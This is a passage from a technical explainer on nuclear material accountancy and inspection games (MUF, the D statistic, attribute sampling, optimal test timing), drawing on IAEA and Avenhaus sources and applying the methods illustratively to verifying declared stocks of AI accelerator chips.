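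False alarms are also more disruptive at a plutonium plant than at an airport, where a passenger who sets off a metal detector loses a few minutes. Smith, Stirpe and Shipley (1980), in *Dynamic Materials Accounting Systems*, note that the acceptable false-alarm rate depends on the consequences of wrongly concluding that material is gone, which might include shutting down the plant.

### What seals, cameras and better instruments add

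Defenders of safeguards answer that inspectors also use seals, cameras and unattended instruments, which record whether anyone has opened a container or moved material. Where material is hard to verify by measurement, inspectors normally apply two of these measures at once. Smith and colleagues, who designed accounting systems at the Los Alamos laboratory, add that accountancy makes the other measures more effective. To stay within the measurement error, a thief has to steal small amounts many times, and each theft exposes him to cameras and guards as well as to the accounts.

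This is a good answer to the claim that diverting 8 kg from a large plant would be easy, but it also means that detection would depend mostly on measures other than accountancy. Suppose, for illustration, that cameras and seals had an 80% chance of detecting a diversion and that the Rokkasho balance independently had a 6% chance. Together they would miss it 0.20 × 0.94 ≈ 19% of the time, so the chance of detection would be 81%, about one percentage point higher than with cameras and seals alone.

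When a seal or camera fails, inspectors also have to rely on measurement. According to the IAEA's glossary, a broken seal or a gap in the recording doesn't necessarily mean that material is missing, and inspectors ultimately settle the matter by verifying the material. If the seal was on a drum, they can measure the drum again. If the camera was watching a process line that handles tonnes of plutonium, the new measurement may be too uncertain to reveal the loss of 8 kg.

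Better measurement would deal with the problem more directly. In 1980 Smith and colleagues simulated a system of frequent balances for a reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, and judged that such systems could come close to the detection standards the IAEA recommended. But the plant wasn't operating, and some of the instruments were still under development. Lyman notes that in 2001 the IAEA still expected an uncertainty of 1% in closing a balance at a reprocessing plant, the same figure Miller used in 1990.

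The form of the material affects how large a loss must be to be reliably detected. In the mid-1990s, press reports estimated that fuel scrap at Japan's Tokai nuclear site contained 100 to 150 kg of plutonium. Much of the scrap was contaminated with moisture or light elements that interfered with the neutron counters, so measurements of the worst scrap had uncertainties of 10% to 50%, far above the IAEA's 4% standard. At 10% uncertainty, σ for 150 kg is 15 kg, and by the 3.29σ rule a loss would have to be about 49 kg to have a 95% probability of detection. The IAEA wanted the operator to purify the scrap so that a laboratory could analyse uniform samples. The parties formally agreed on a five-year programme only in 1998.

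Rokkasho's safeguards system, which engineers from several countries began developing in the early 1990s, was the most advanced of its time. Lyman had seen no report claiming that it could meet the IAEA's detection goals. Its developers said the most important reason for its success was full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator, but a state diverting plutonium would be unlikely to cooperate as fully.

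### From an alarm to an explanation

The IAEA, the European Commission's Euratom inspectors and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission all have to compare a discrepancy with its uncertainty. In the US, MUF is called the "inventory difference" and sigma-MUF is its standard error. The US regulations are in Part 74 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Shoman notes that regulators have different accounting goals, although all want to detect unauthorised removal. According to Lyman, Euratom uses the same timeliness criterion as the IAEA, one significant quantity within one month.

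After an alarm, the first step is to look for an explanation, which can take far longer than a month. At a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai, powder built up inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg. The operator, PNC, could measure the powder in place, but with an uncertainty of about 15%, or about 10 kg for 69 kg of plutonium. So even if the measurements put all 69 kg in the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not rule out with 95% confidence that a significant quantity was missing.

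The IAEA asked PNC to cut the gloveboxes open, remove the powder and have it analysed chemically. PNC resisted until a campaign group, the Nuclear Control Institute, disclosed the discrepancy in 1994. PNC then shut the plant and spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment. In November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg, an upper limit still larger than a significant quantity.

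Euratom's inspectors reported an "unacceptable amount" of MUF at the French plutonium plant at Cadarache in 2002, and high values again in 2003. In September 2004 the press reported that Euratom had accepted the operator's explanation, which involved poorly documented old material and differences between the operator's measurements and the inspectors'. Lyman concludes from such cases that the IAEA has been too reluctant to treat an unresolved discrepancy as a violation. But inspectors had reason to hesitate, because measurement problems and leftover material were credible explanations in both cases.

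Readers can't tell whether a published MUF is cause for alarm unless they also know σ. In February 2005, an audit of the British nuclear site at Sellafield reported a plutonium MUF of 29.6 kg. The operator insisted that the figure did not mean anyone had removed material. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 29.6 kg is significant only if σ is below 18 kg.

### A balance below the threshold

When MUF stays below the threshold, measurement error is enough to explain it, but the inspector can't rule out other causes. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes "diversion into MUF", in which the diverter leaves a gap in the balance and counts on inspectors mistaking it for measurement error.

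Smith and colleagues simulated ten successive balances in which a thief took 25 g each period, or 250 g in all. They tested the total of the ten balances, which had a σ of 100 g and therefore a threshold of 165 g. The test had an 80% chance of detecting a 250 g loss, but in this simulation the measurement errors happened to add up to −98 g. The total came to 152 g, so the test gave no alarm.

An inspector can calculate a one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the loss by adding 1.645σ to the observed MUF. With a σ of 5.1 kg, even a MUF of zero is compatible with a loss of up to 8.4 kg. On Miller's assumptions, a MUF of zero at Rokkasho would be compatible with a loss of up to 123 kg.

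The reassurance from a result below the threshold also depends on the test's chance of detecting a loss. Suppose, for illustration, that somebody diverts 8 kg in one of every 100 balance periods. With a σ of 5.1 kg, the absence of an alarm lowers the probability of a diversion from 1% to about 0.6%. At Rokkasho, it lowers the probability only to 0.99%, because the test would almost certainly miss the diversion. Even with a σ of 5.1 kg, fewer than one alarm in ten would come from a real diversion, because 10,000 balances would produce about 47 true alarms and 495 false ones.

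## Checking declarations that may be false

MUF is calculated from the operator's entries, so an operator can hide a diversion by falsifying them. If he takes 8 kg of plutonium and overstates the closing inventory by 8 kg, MUF stays near zero, and the test on a single balance can't detect the loss. Inspectors therefore remeasure some of the operator's items themselves.

A false entry can also be an honest mistake, such as when a clerk miscopies a weight. The IAEA's 1982 manual still assumes in its inspection plans that every false entry is meant to hide a diversion, so that the plans work in the worst case.

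### The D statistic

The inspector divides the operator's items into classes, such as containers of incoming powder or trays of pellets. In each class he measures a random sample, subtracts his value for each item from the operator's, and averages the differences. He multiplies the average by the number of items in the class, then adds up the classes with the signs they have in the balance equation:

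D = Σ Aₖ · Nₖ · dₖ

Nₖ is the number of items in class k, and dₖ is the average difference. Aₖ is +1 for the opening inventory and receipts, and −1 for shipments and the closing inventory. D estimates how far errors or falsehoods in the operator's records have shifted MUF.

Suppose a plant's closing inventory is 20 cans and the operator has recorded 2.0 kg of plutonium for each. The inspector measures five cans and finds 1.6 kg on average. The difference of 0.4 kg per can extrapolates to 8 kg for all 20. The closing inventory enters the calculation with a minus sign, so D is −8 kg. If the operator reported a MUF of 0.5 kg, MUF − D is 8.5 kg.

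The IAEA manual shows how different lies change the three figures. In its example, a plant opens with 1,000 units, receives 500 and ships 800, so it should close with 700, but somebody has removed 100. The example ignores measurement error and assumes the inspector checks everything.

| What the operator does to the records | MUF | D | MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them truthful | 100 | 0 | 100 |
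| Overstates the closing inventory by 100 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Overstates shipments by 20 and the closing inventory by 30 | 50 | −50 | 100 |
| Understates the opening inventory by 100 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Understates the opening inventory by 100 and the closing one by 40 | 40 | −60 | 100 |

In the last row, the operator understates both inventories, hoping that the inspector will blame a badly calibrated instrument. MUF − D is still 100.

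When the inspector measures every item, D is the operator's MUF minus the MUF that the inspector would calculate from his own measurements, so MUF − D is the inspector's MUF. When he measures only a sample, MUF − D is the operator's balance corrected by the average disagreement between their measurements, which makes it the inspector's estimate of the true balance.

*Nuclear Safeguards and Non-Proliferation* (2009), a course book from the European Safeguards Research and Development Association (ESARDA), expresses this as an identity in which MUF equals the true balance plus the sum of all discrepancies in the records. If a significant quantity is gone, the MUF, the discrepancies or both must be abnormal. Nobody can observe the discrepancies directly, so the inspector has to estimate them by measuring.

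### One test or two

The inspector can test D first and, if it shows no sign of false records, accept the operator's MUF and test that. Alternatively, he can run a single test on MUF − D. For this he needs its standard deviation, which comes from

variance of (MUF − D) = variance of D − variance of MUF + 2V₀

V₀ is the variance from systematic errors that both parties share, for example because they take samples in the same way. The variance of MUF has a minus sign because the operator's measurement errors affect both MUF and D and largely cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

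For the plutonium fuel plant in the IAEA manual, the standard deviations are 3.28 kg for MUF, 5.23 kg for D and 4.59 kg for MUF − D. The table applies the one-sided test from the previous section to these values for a diversion of 8 kg. The total false-alarm probability is about 5% in every column, so each of the two separate tests has a false-alarm probability of 2.5%. The calculation assumes that an operator who falsifies data changes every item in a class by the same amount.

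| How the operator takes 8 kg | MUF alone | D alone | Separate tests of D and MUF | MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the whole gap in MUF | 79% | 5% | 70% | 54% |
| Hides all of it in false records | 5% | 45% | 36% | 54% |
| Leaves 2 kg in MUF and hides 6 kg | 15% | 31% | 29% | 54% |

A test on MUF − D detects the loss 54% of the time, however the operator splits it between material left unaccounted for and material hidden by false declarations. Separate tests on MUF and D detect the loss more often if the operator falsifies nothing, but an operator who knows the procedure can keep the probability of detection down to 29%.

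Avenhaus, Beedgen and Neu (1980) proved a general version of this result in *Verification of Nuclear Material Balances*. They treated inspection as a game in which the operator chooses how much material to hide in false records and how much to leave in MUF, while the inspector chooses a test with a fixed false-alarm probability. They showed that no test has a higher detection probability against the operator's best choice than the test on MUF − D. The proof assumes that measurement errors are normally distributed and that the operator falsifies all the data in a class by the same amount.

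Against such an inspector, the operator does best to hide the whole gap in the records and leave nothing in MUF. The inspector still has to take MUF into account. As Avenhaus and colleagues point out, if the inspector tested only D, the operator would keep the records truthful and leave the whole gap in MUF. The D test would then detect it no more often than it gives false alarms, which is the 5% in the table's first row.

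They also found that separate tests can do better than MUF − D against some ways of splitting the loss when the variance of D is more than twice that of MUF, as it is at the plutonium fuel plant. In calculations for a plant in Hanau, Germany, that made highly enriched uranium fuel, separate tests did better when the operator hid only a little of the loss, but MUF − D did better over most of the range. An inspector who can't know how the loss is split has reason to prefer the test with the better worst case.

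MUF − D has the practical advantage that it doesn't depend on the operator's systematic error, which the inspector may find hard to verify and which a dishonest operator could exaggerate to make a large MUF look normal. But the operator often tests MUF for his own purposes, and if the inspector's combined test gives a different result, they have to reconcile the two.

The optimality result also covers only one balance period. Over several periods, a falsifier must keep his records consistent with each other, which gives the inspector more chances to catch him. *Verification of the near real time accountancy data* concludes that the best statistic for a series of periods is a combination of MUF and D weighted by their variances. *International safeguards for a MOX facility*, a Los Alamos study of a plant making mixed plutonium and uranium fuel, reports that many methods for a series of MUFs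 also work on a series of MUF − D values, so MUF − D remains usable.

The more important assumption is that the operator alters every item equally. Suppose he instead takes the same 8 kg by emptying four of the 20 cans. D is still −8 kg on average, but a sample of five cans misses all four empty ones 28% of the time, which gives a D of about zero. The sample includes exactly one empty can 47% of the time, which gives −8 kg, and otherwise D is −16 kg or lower. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, also from Los Alamos, warns that falsification increases the spread of D in this way, and that detection probabilities calculated without allowing for the increase can be far too high. For losses of this kind, the probability that the sample includes at least one empty can is a more useful measure.

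### How many items to check

An item has a gross defect if it is missing, empty or a dummy, and a partial defect if a substantial part of its contents is missing. In attribute sampling, the inspector looks for defective items in a random sample and records only whether each item passes or fails. Finding a single defective item counts as detection.

Suppose that a list contains N items, that r of them are defective, and that the inspector checks n at random. The chance that a particular defective item escapes the sample is 1 − n/N. If it does, the n checks all fall on the other N − 1 items, so the chance that a second defective item also escapes is 1 − n/(N − 1). Continuing in this way gives the probability β of missing all r defects:

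β = (1 − n/N) × (1 − n/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(N − r + 1))

When r is small compared with N, the factors are almost equal, so β ≈ (1 − n/N)ʳ. Solving for n gives

n = N(1 − β^(1/r))

The inspector rounds the result up. Every factor after the first is slightly smaller than 1 − n/N, so the true β is below the approximation and the formula gives slightly more checks than necessary. The error is large on very short lists. Avenhaus and colleagues note that with five items, three defects and two checks, the true chance of missing every defect is 10%, while the approximation gives 21.6%. According to ESARDA, the IAEA uses this formula extensively in routine inspections.

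The inspector sets r to the smallest number of items that a diverter would have to empty to obtain the goal quantity. The uranium plant in the IAEA manual has 12,000 containers of 20 kg each. Diverting 1,500 kg would mean emptying 75 of them, and the inspector needs 470 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. In a store of 360 cans with 0.375 kg of plutonium each, diverting 8 kg would mean emptying about 21 cans, and 48 checks are enough for the same chance.

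A diverter can't improve his odds by taking part of the goal quantity from each of several classes. The inspector makes the sample in every class large enough that, if the whole goal quantity were taken from that class, the chance of not detecting it would be β. If the diverter takes only a fraction f of the goal quantity from a class, the chance of not detecting it there is about β^f. The fractions add up to one, so the chances multiply to about β. In the manual's example with seven classes, three ways of dividing 1,500 kg gave the diverter a 4.3% to 4.9% chance of escaping detection.

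Detecting partial defects requires a better instrument. An inspector who tips a container to judge its weight will notice if it is empty, but not if a tenth of the contents is missing. If his quick check reveals only losses above 20%, a diverter can obtain 1,500 kg without being detected by that check, by taking just under 20% from each of 375 containers. Because so many containers would then have defects, the inspector needs to measure only 96 containers accurately to have a 95% chance of including a defective one.

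A diverter who takes even less from each item can hide the loss within the measurement error, so the inspector needs the D statistic. According to ESARDA's course book, if the inspector measures only one item, the diverter should spread a small total loss over all the items. But if the total is too large for measurement error to hide, he should take it all from one item, to reduce the chance that the inspector picks a falsified one. Inspectors therefore combine quick checks of many items with accurate measurements of a few.

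### Sampling a list of chips

The use of these methods for AI accelerators is inferred from nuclear practice, and the numbers here are illustrative. Nobody can remove a tenth of a chip's contents, so the relevant defects are gross defects: an empty slot, a dummy, or a cheaper model with a false label.

Suppose a company declares 100,000 accelerators. The formula gives the number of random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing accelerator.

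| Chips missing | Share of the list | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 300 |
| 100 | 0.1% | about 2,950 |
| 10 | 0.01% | about 25,900 |
| 1 | 0.001% | 95,000 |

As long as the sample is a small part of the list, the number of checks needed is about three divided by the share missing. This number hardly depends on the length of the list, so 300 checks would also reveal a 1% shortfall among a million chips. Sampling can therefore find large diversions from large stocks with few checks, but to find a handful of missing chips, inspectors would have to check a large part of the list.

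If 300 checks find no absence, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the list is missing. If they find three, extrapolating to the whole list gives 1,000 missing chips. This is the D statistic again, because the books balance, so MUF is zero, D is −1,000 and MUF − D is 1,000. The estimate is rough, since three absences in 300 checks are compatible with anything from about 200 to 2,900 missing chips. The inspector also can't tell from the count why the chips are absent.

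These figures hold only under several conditions. One is that the company must give the inspector a fixed list of serial numbers and locations before he draws the sample. If it can amend the list afterwards, it can declare that the chips he asks for were scrapped last month.

The inspector must also choose chips at random from the whole list. Checking 300 chips in the most accessible hall gives little information about the other halls. Checking whole servers to save time also weakens the sample. If each server holds eight accelerators and the 1,000 missing chips were removed as 125 complete servers, checking 300 chips in 38 randomly chosen servers provides only 38 independent checks. The chance of detecting a missing chip falls from 95% to about 32%.

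The inspector has to distinguish the declared chip from a substitute at each check, and a label may not be enough. If the inspector recognises a dummy only half the time, about 600 checks are needed instead of 300 for the same probability of detecting at least one of 1,000 dummies.

Finally, chips must not move between sites during the count. On average, a sample of 300 includes only three of the 1,000 missing chips. A company that learned the selected serial numbers a day in advance, and still had access to the diverted chips, could bring those three back and pass. The inspector should therefore reveal the selection only on arrival, and either visit all the sites at the same time or prevent transfers between visits. Nuclear inspectors similarly use tamper-indicating seals to keep material in place until they verify it.

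Even a perfect sample covers only the declared chips. If the company bought 110,000 accelerators and declared 100,000, a complete count of the listed chips could still find nothing wrong. The IAEA manual describes the same limit for nuclear plants, where material that nobody presents for inspection is not under safeguards. To find the other 10,000 chips, an inspector would need evidence from outside the company's list, such as the manufacturer's sales records.

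## When the diverter chooses the timing

An inspector with one balance has to choose only a threshold. If he has several balances in a year, he also has to decide how to combine them. A diverter who wants 8 kg of plutonium can take it all in March or a little every month. The best choice for each depends on what the other does. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) therefore treats inspection as a game based on a statistical test, in which the person being inspected can influence the data.

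### Two periods, one theft

The basic game has n balance periods. The inspector picks a test whose total false-alarm probability over all the periods is fixed, usually at 5%. The diverter splits a total M into amounts m₁, m₂, …, mₙ, one for each period. The inspector tries to maximize the probability of detection by the end of the last period, and the diverter tries to minimize it. The operator's records are assumed not to be falsified, so the diverter can hide a theft only by timing it well.

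Suppose there are two periods with independent measurement errors, each with a σ of 3 kg, and the diverter wants to take 8 kg in total. The inspector could add the two MUFs together. The sum has a σ of √(9 + 9) = 4.24 kg, so a 5% false-alarm probability puts the alarm threshold at 6.98 kg. The inspector could instead test each period separately. Keeping the total false-alarm probability at 5% then limits each test to 2.5%, and both thresholds are 5.86 kg. An inspector convinced that any theft will happen early might test only the first period.

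| Test | 4 kg, then 4 kg | 6 kg, then 2 kg | All 8 kg in the first period | All 8 kg in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of both MUFs | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Each period separately | 46% | 57% | 77% | 77% |
| First period only | 38% | 64% | 85% | 5% |

Separate tests are better at detecting a single large theft. But a diverter who knows that the inspector uses them will split the 8 kg evenly, which lowers the detection probability to 46%. Splitting the theft doesn't help him against a test of the sum, because taking 8 kg raises the sum by 8 kg on average however he divides it.

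### Why no test has a better guarantee than the sum

Avenhaus and Jaech, in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space*, showed that this holds for any number of periods. If the inspector cares only about detection by the end of a fixed time, the test with the highest guaranteed detection probability uses only the sum of all the MUFs. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, set out the argument using the covariance matrix V of the MUFs, a square table with each period's variance on the diagonal and the covariances between periods elsewhere.

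The argument starts with an inspector who knows how the diverter will split the loss. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistics, gives him the best test for his false-alarm probability: he compares how likely the observed MUFs would be with that loss and without it. When the errors are normally distributed, this comparison reduces to a weighted sum of the MUFs, with weights V⁻¹m, where m is the list of amounts taken. At a 5% false-alarm probability, the test detects the loss with probability

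Φ(√(mᵀV⁻¹m) − 1.645)

The diverter then looks for the split that makes this probability as small as possible. Minimising mᵀV⁻¹m for a fixed total M gives

mᵢ = M × (sum of row i of V) / (sum of all entries of V)

So the worst-case loss in each period is proportional to that period's row sum in the covariance matrix. In the two-period example, both row sums are 9, so the worst case is a loss of 4 kg in each period.

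With this worst-case split, the weights V⁻¹m are the same for every period, so the inspector's best test is the sum. The split and the sum form a saddle point, meaning that neither the diverter nor the inspector gains by changing their choice alone. The diverter doesn't need to keep his plan secret, since an inspector who knew it would still use the sum. The guaranteed detection probability is Φ(M/σ − 1.645), where σ² is the sum of all the entries of V.

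The inventories between the first and the last cancel out of the sum, because each enters it once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign. Twelve monthly balances therefore guarantee no higher probability of detection over the year than one annual balance that uses the same measurements of the flows and of the first and last inventories.

The intermediate inventories do affect the diverter's plan. He should divide his total among the periods in proportion to the row sums of the MUFs' covariance matrix, which measure the error in each period that doesn't cancel when the MUFs are added. Suppose the inventory between two periods has an error variance of 4 kg². An overstatement of that inventory lowers the first MUF and raises the second by the same amount, so their covariance is −4 kg². If the MUFs have variances of 9 and 19 kg², the row sums are 9 − 4 = 5 and 19 − 4 = 15, and a diverter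 who wants 8 kg should take 2 kg in the first period and 6 kg in the second.

A strongly negative covariance could make a row sum negative, and under the formula the diverter would then have to put material back. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994) show in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* that this can't happen in a two-period balance if the errors of the inventories and flows are independent. The algebra doesn't involve time, so the same argument applies to neighbouring balance areas, where one area's shipment is the next one's receipt.

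### How far the assumptions matter

The assumption of a fixed M matters little for the choice of test. The threshold for the sum depends on σ and the false-alarm probability but not on M, so the inspector can use the same test however much the diverter wants to take. M affects only the guaranteed probability of detection, which in the example is 24% for 4 kg and 98% for 16 kg.

The inspector also has to know the covariance matrix, and this assumption is more likely to fail. The two periods in the example had independent errors. If one calibration covers both periods, its systematic error tends to make the two MUFs wrong in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.5, the σ of the sum rises from 4.24 kg to 5.20 kg. An inspector who overlooked the correlation and kept the 6.98 kg threshold would have a false-alarm probability of 9% instead of 5%. If he corrected the threshold, his chance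 of detecting 8 kg would fall from 60% to 46%. He needs only the total of the matrix's entries to test the sum, but he needs the whole matrix to calculate the Neyman–Pearson weights for any other split.

The theorem also assumes a worst-case diverter who knows the test and can spread his thefts over time at will. An employee who has only one chance to steal can't spread his thefts. In the example, if an inspector thought the probability of a single theft was above about 43%, and that the only alternative was an even split, he would detect more thefts on average with separate tests. A state that runs its own plants and knows the IAEA's procedures is closer to the theorem's diverter.

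The fixed horizon is the easiest assumption to exploit. If the two periods are the halves of a calendar year and the inspector tests each year's sum, a diverter who takes 4 kg in the second half of one year and 4 kg in the first half of the next adds only 4 kg to each annual sum. Each test has a 24% chance of detecting the diversion, and the two together have a 42% chance, even though the inspector now accepts almost a 10% chance of a false alarm over the two years.

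Testing without an end date removes the boundary, but with most tests a false alarm becomes certain if the testing goes on forever, as Avenhaus and colleagues point out in their 1985 report. The inspector therefore has to fix the average time until the first false alarm instead of the total probability of one. Avenhaus and colleagues know of no solution to that problem comparable to the Neyman–Pearson test. An open-ended test also suits the IAEA poorly because the agency has to state at regular intervals whether material is missing.

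### The price of an early alarm

According to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), an inspector wants to deter illegal activity and, failing that, to detect it with the highest possible probability and as soon as possible. The sum favors probability of detection over speed, since it can't give an alarm before the end of the year.

An obvious compromise is to test the running total after every period. In the two-period example, suppose the inspector gives both tests the same false-alarm probability and keeps the overall probability of a false alarm at 5%. If the diverter takes all 8 kg in the first period, the inspector detects the theft 81% of the time, nearly always at the end of that period. If the diverter splits the theft evenly between the periods, the inspector detects it 55% of the time. But if the diverter takes everything in the second period, the detection probability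 is only about 50%, because the inspector has used part of his false-alarm allowance on the earlier test.

The 1985 report proves that the last period is always the diverter's best choice against a running total. It also shows that an inspector who wants the highest guaranteed detection probability should give the early tests no false-alarm allowance, provided that the loss is large enough for the final test to detect it at least half the time. He is then back to testing only the annual sum. *Verification of the near real time accountancy data* draws a practical lesson for plants that close balances every few weeks. Even where speed is the main aim, the inspector should know the highest attainable detection probability to judge how much a faster test gives up, which here is ten percentage points.

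Avenhaus and Zamir account for the value of time in a two-period game by giving the inspector an extra loss for material that leaves in the first period. The diverter sees the first MUF and may abandon his plan if it looks too risky. They prove that in equilibrium both players use thresholds. The inspector raises an alarm if MUF is above a certain value, and his threshold for the second MUF is lower when the first was higher.

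The equations were too complicated to solve by hand, so Avenhaus and Zamir calculated equilibria numerically, assuming that the diverter has a single plan for how much to take first. In one set of runs, the diverter's loss from detection was twice his gain from success. When early losses mattered little to the inspector, the diverter took half the material in each period. When they mattered much more, the inspector lowered his first threshold by almost half, and the diverter took only 32% in the first period. Yet the probability of detection stayed at about 40%. The diverter never abandoned his plan, because any first MUF high enough to deter him would already have set off the alarm.

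### Choosing a date for the inspection

Timing matters even when measurement error plays no role. Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, solves a game in which every inspection reveals an earlier theft with certainty. The inspector always visits at the end of the year and may make one more visit during the year. The diverter chooses when to begin, and his payoff is the time until the next inspection, which the inspector wants to keep short. If the theft begins at the same moment as the interim visit, the inspector doesn't detect it until the end of the year.

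If the inspector always came at midyear, the diverter would have six months whether he started on 1 January or just after the visit. Any other fixed date would give him longer. The inspector can do better by choosing the date at random.

Suppose that he can come only at the end of the first, second or third quarter. Krieger's formulas give these equilibrium probabilities:

| Time | Theft begins | Interim inspection |
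|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 1/3 | – |
| End of first quarter | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| End of second quarter | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| End of third quarter | 0 | 1/6 |

A diverter who starts at the beginning of the year expects to have 1 × 1/3 + 2 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/6 = 1.83 quarters, or 5.5 months, before detection. If he waits until the end of the first quarter, he has three quarters if the inspector comes on that date, one if the inspector comes at midyear and two if the inspector comes later. The average is again 1.83 quarters. Starting at midyear also gives 1.83, and starting later gives only one. The diverter therefore can't expect more than 5.5 months. A similar calculation using the diverter's own probabilities shows that the inspector can't reduce this average.

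Having more possible dates helps the inspector, even though he still makes only one interim visit. The expected time falls to about 4.7 months if he can choose any month-end, and to 1/e of a year, or 4.4 months, if he can visit at any moment. In the continuous case, he never visits after the first 63% of the year, because the final inspection is close enough by then. The diverter starts at once with 37% probability and otherwise picks a random later moment, also within the first 63%. Krieger cites a 1996 book by Avenhaus and Canty for the proof of the continuous case.

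Making visits unpredictable shortens the expected delay from 6 months to 4.4 without adding visits. This is useful, but 4.4 months is still far longer than the IAEA's old one-month goal for separated plutonium. The result also assumes that an inspector can arrive unannounced and that the visit will show conclusively whether material is missing, which is doubtful for material in a running process.

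### From detection to deterrence

In the games so far, the diverter has already decided to steal. Whether he should depends on the penalty as well as the chance of detection. He gains 1 if the diversion goes undetected and loses b if it is detected. In the two-period example, testing the sum gives a 60% chance of detection, so he expects to lose by stealing if b is above 0.67. With separate tests, he would split the theft evenly between the periods, and b would have to exceed 1.2 to deter him. At Rokkasho, on Miller's assumptions, the chance of detecting a diversion of 8 kg was 6%, so the penalty would have to be about 15 times the gain.

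These figures assume that false alarms do an honest operator no harm. If a false alarm harms him half as much as a true one, the figure for Rokkasho rises to about 25, because he avoids very few alarms by being honest.

Harsher penalties can increase undetected diversion when the inspector also dislikes raising alarms. In another set of runs by Avenhaus and Zamir, as the penalty b rose from 0.4 to 6, the probability that the operator diverted material fell from 87% to 41%. But the inspector, expecting fewer thefts, raised his thresholds, and the chance of missing a theft rose from 14% to 84%. The probability of an undetected diversion rose from 12% to 38% before falling slightly. The exact numbers depend on invented payoffs, but the mechanism is general. In equilibrium, each player adjusts to the other until the diverter is indifferent between honesty and theft.

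An inspector can avoid this by announcing the test beforehand and committing to it, which game theorists call inspector leadership. Avenhaus and Zamir report that the operator then behaves legally in equilibrium, and that thresholds slightly stricter than the equilibrium ones make legal behaviour strictly better for the operator. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, finds something similar for an inspector with a limited number of visits. If the inspector commits to a randomised schedule, the other side acts legally as long as inspections remain. In von Stengel's game, a thief may collect nuclear material over several stages towards a target amount, and the inspector can choose the best schedule without knowing how much the thief already has.

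Commitment requires the inspector to keep checking when he no longer expects to find anything. A budget cut after several quiet years would undermine that commitment.

### When a diverter would take chips

Applying these games to AI accelerators is an inference, and the numbers here are illustrative. The diverter in the nuclear games can wait because plutonium keeps most of its value to a bomb-maker for years, whereas a stolen accelerator loses value as faster chips come out.

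Suppose the unexplained discrepancies in a chip account are independent from one half-year to the next, with a σ of 300 chips, and a thief wants to steal 800 chips. Both numbers are 100 times those in the two-period example. Chips lose 15% of their initial value every half-year, and the thief loses all the stolen chips if he is detected. The table shows how much of their initial value he can expect to keep.

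| Test | All 800 in the first half-year | 400 in each | All 800 in the second half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of both periods | 40% | 37% | 34% |
| Each period separately | 23% | 50% | 20% |
| Running total | 19% | 42% | 42% |

Against the sum, the thief is no longer indifferent to timing and takes everything at once, because delay reduces the value of the theft without making it harder to detect. Against separate tests he still splits the theft, because the gain in secrecy is much larger than the loss of value. Against the running total, his best plan is to take about 240 chips first and the rest later, which gives him 44%.

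The sum therefore remains the best of the three, but its lead over the running total is small and disappears if chips lose about a quarter of their value every half-year. Because chips depreciate, a thief who waits gets less value from them, so the inspector gives up less by testing early. The case for early tests is also stronger than the table shows, because a thief can train models on the chips until the alarm comes, and a late alarm can't undo that training.

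Krieger's game fits this situation well because its payoff is the time before discovery. If the value of using a chip declines steadily, both players can measure the year in units of remaining value instead of months, and the solution has the same form. A decline of 30% a year moves the latest sensible date for the interim inspection from 7.6 months to 7.1 and the median date from 4.7 to 4.2, a shift of only about two weeks. A large mid-year delivery of new chips could matter more, since a thief might wait for it.

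A chip thief also has no equivalent of the 8 kg significant quantity. Every extra accelerator is useful, so he can choose the amount as well as the timing. If he risks only losing what he took, he does best against a test of the annual sum by stealing about 600 chips, with a 42% chance of detection. A fine of twice the chips' value, on top of losing them, would reduce the theft to about 290 chips and the chance of detection to 17%. He would still steal, because the detection probability for a very small theft is hardly above the 5% false-alarm probability. A fine proportional to the chips' value would have to be 19 times that value to make every theft unprofitable.

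## Sequential tests for slow losses

A test on the sum of a year's MUFs has the highest guaranteed probability of detection, but it can't raise an alarm before the year ends. Plants that close a balance every few days or weeks therefore also use sequential tests, which the inspector repeats after each balance. These tests add up evidence of thefts too small to stand out in any one balance. They are harder to design than a test on a single MUF because the MUFs in a series aren't independent.

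### Why successive balances are correlated

An error in measuring the inventory shared by two consecutive periods raises one period's MUF and lowers the other's. If several periods rely on the same calibration, an error in it shifts all their MUFs in the same direction.

Avenhaus and colleagues calculated both effects in 1985 for a model reprocessing plant that handles 10 tonnes of plutonium a year and closes a balance every five working days. The error in measuring its inventory has a variance of 4.5 kg². The systematic errors in measuring its inputs, products and waste have a variance of 6.6 kg² per balance, and these errors stay the same from one balance to the next because nobody recalibrates the instruments. Neighbouring MUFs therefore have a covariance of 6.6 − 4.5 = 2.1 kg², while MUFs further apart have a covariance of 6.6 kg². Each MUF has a variance of 16 kg², so the correlation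 is 0.13 between neighbours and 0.41 between all other pairs, even those months apart.

Each MUF has a σ of 4 kg, but the sum of 60 of them has a σ of 154 kg because the systematic errors add up. The σ of the sum would be 31 kg if the MUFs were independent, and 21 kg if the operator recalibrated the transfer instruments after every balance.

The pattern of covariances also changes when a plant recalibrates its instruments. In *Bayesian Updating of Material Balances Covariance Matrices Using Training Data*, Burr and Hamada work out the covariances for a plant that recalibrates once a year. The last balance of one year and the first of the next share only the random error of the inventory measured between them, so their covariance is negative.

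### Turning the series into independent values

Accountants can remove the correlations before they test. For each new balance, they calculate the MUF expected from the earlier balances, subtract it from the observed MUF, and divide the difference by its standard deviation. The result is called SITMUF, for standardised independent transformed MUF. If nobody has taken anything and the error model is right, the SITMUF values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

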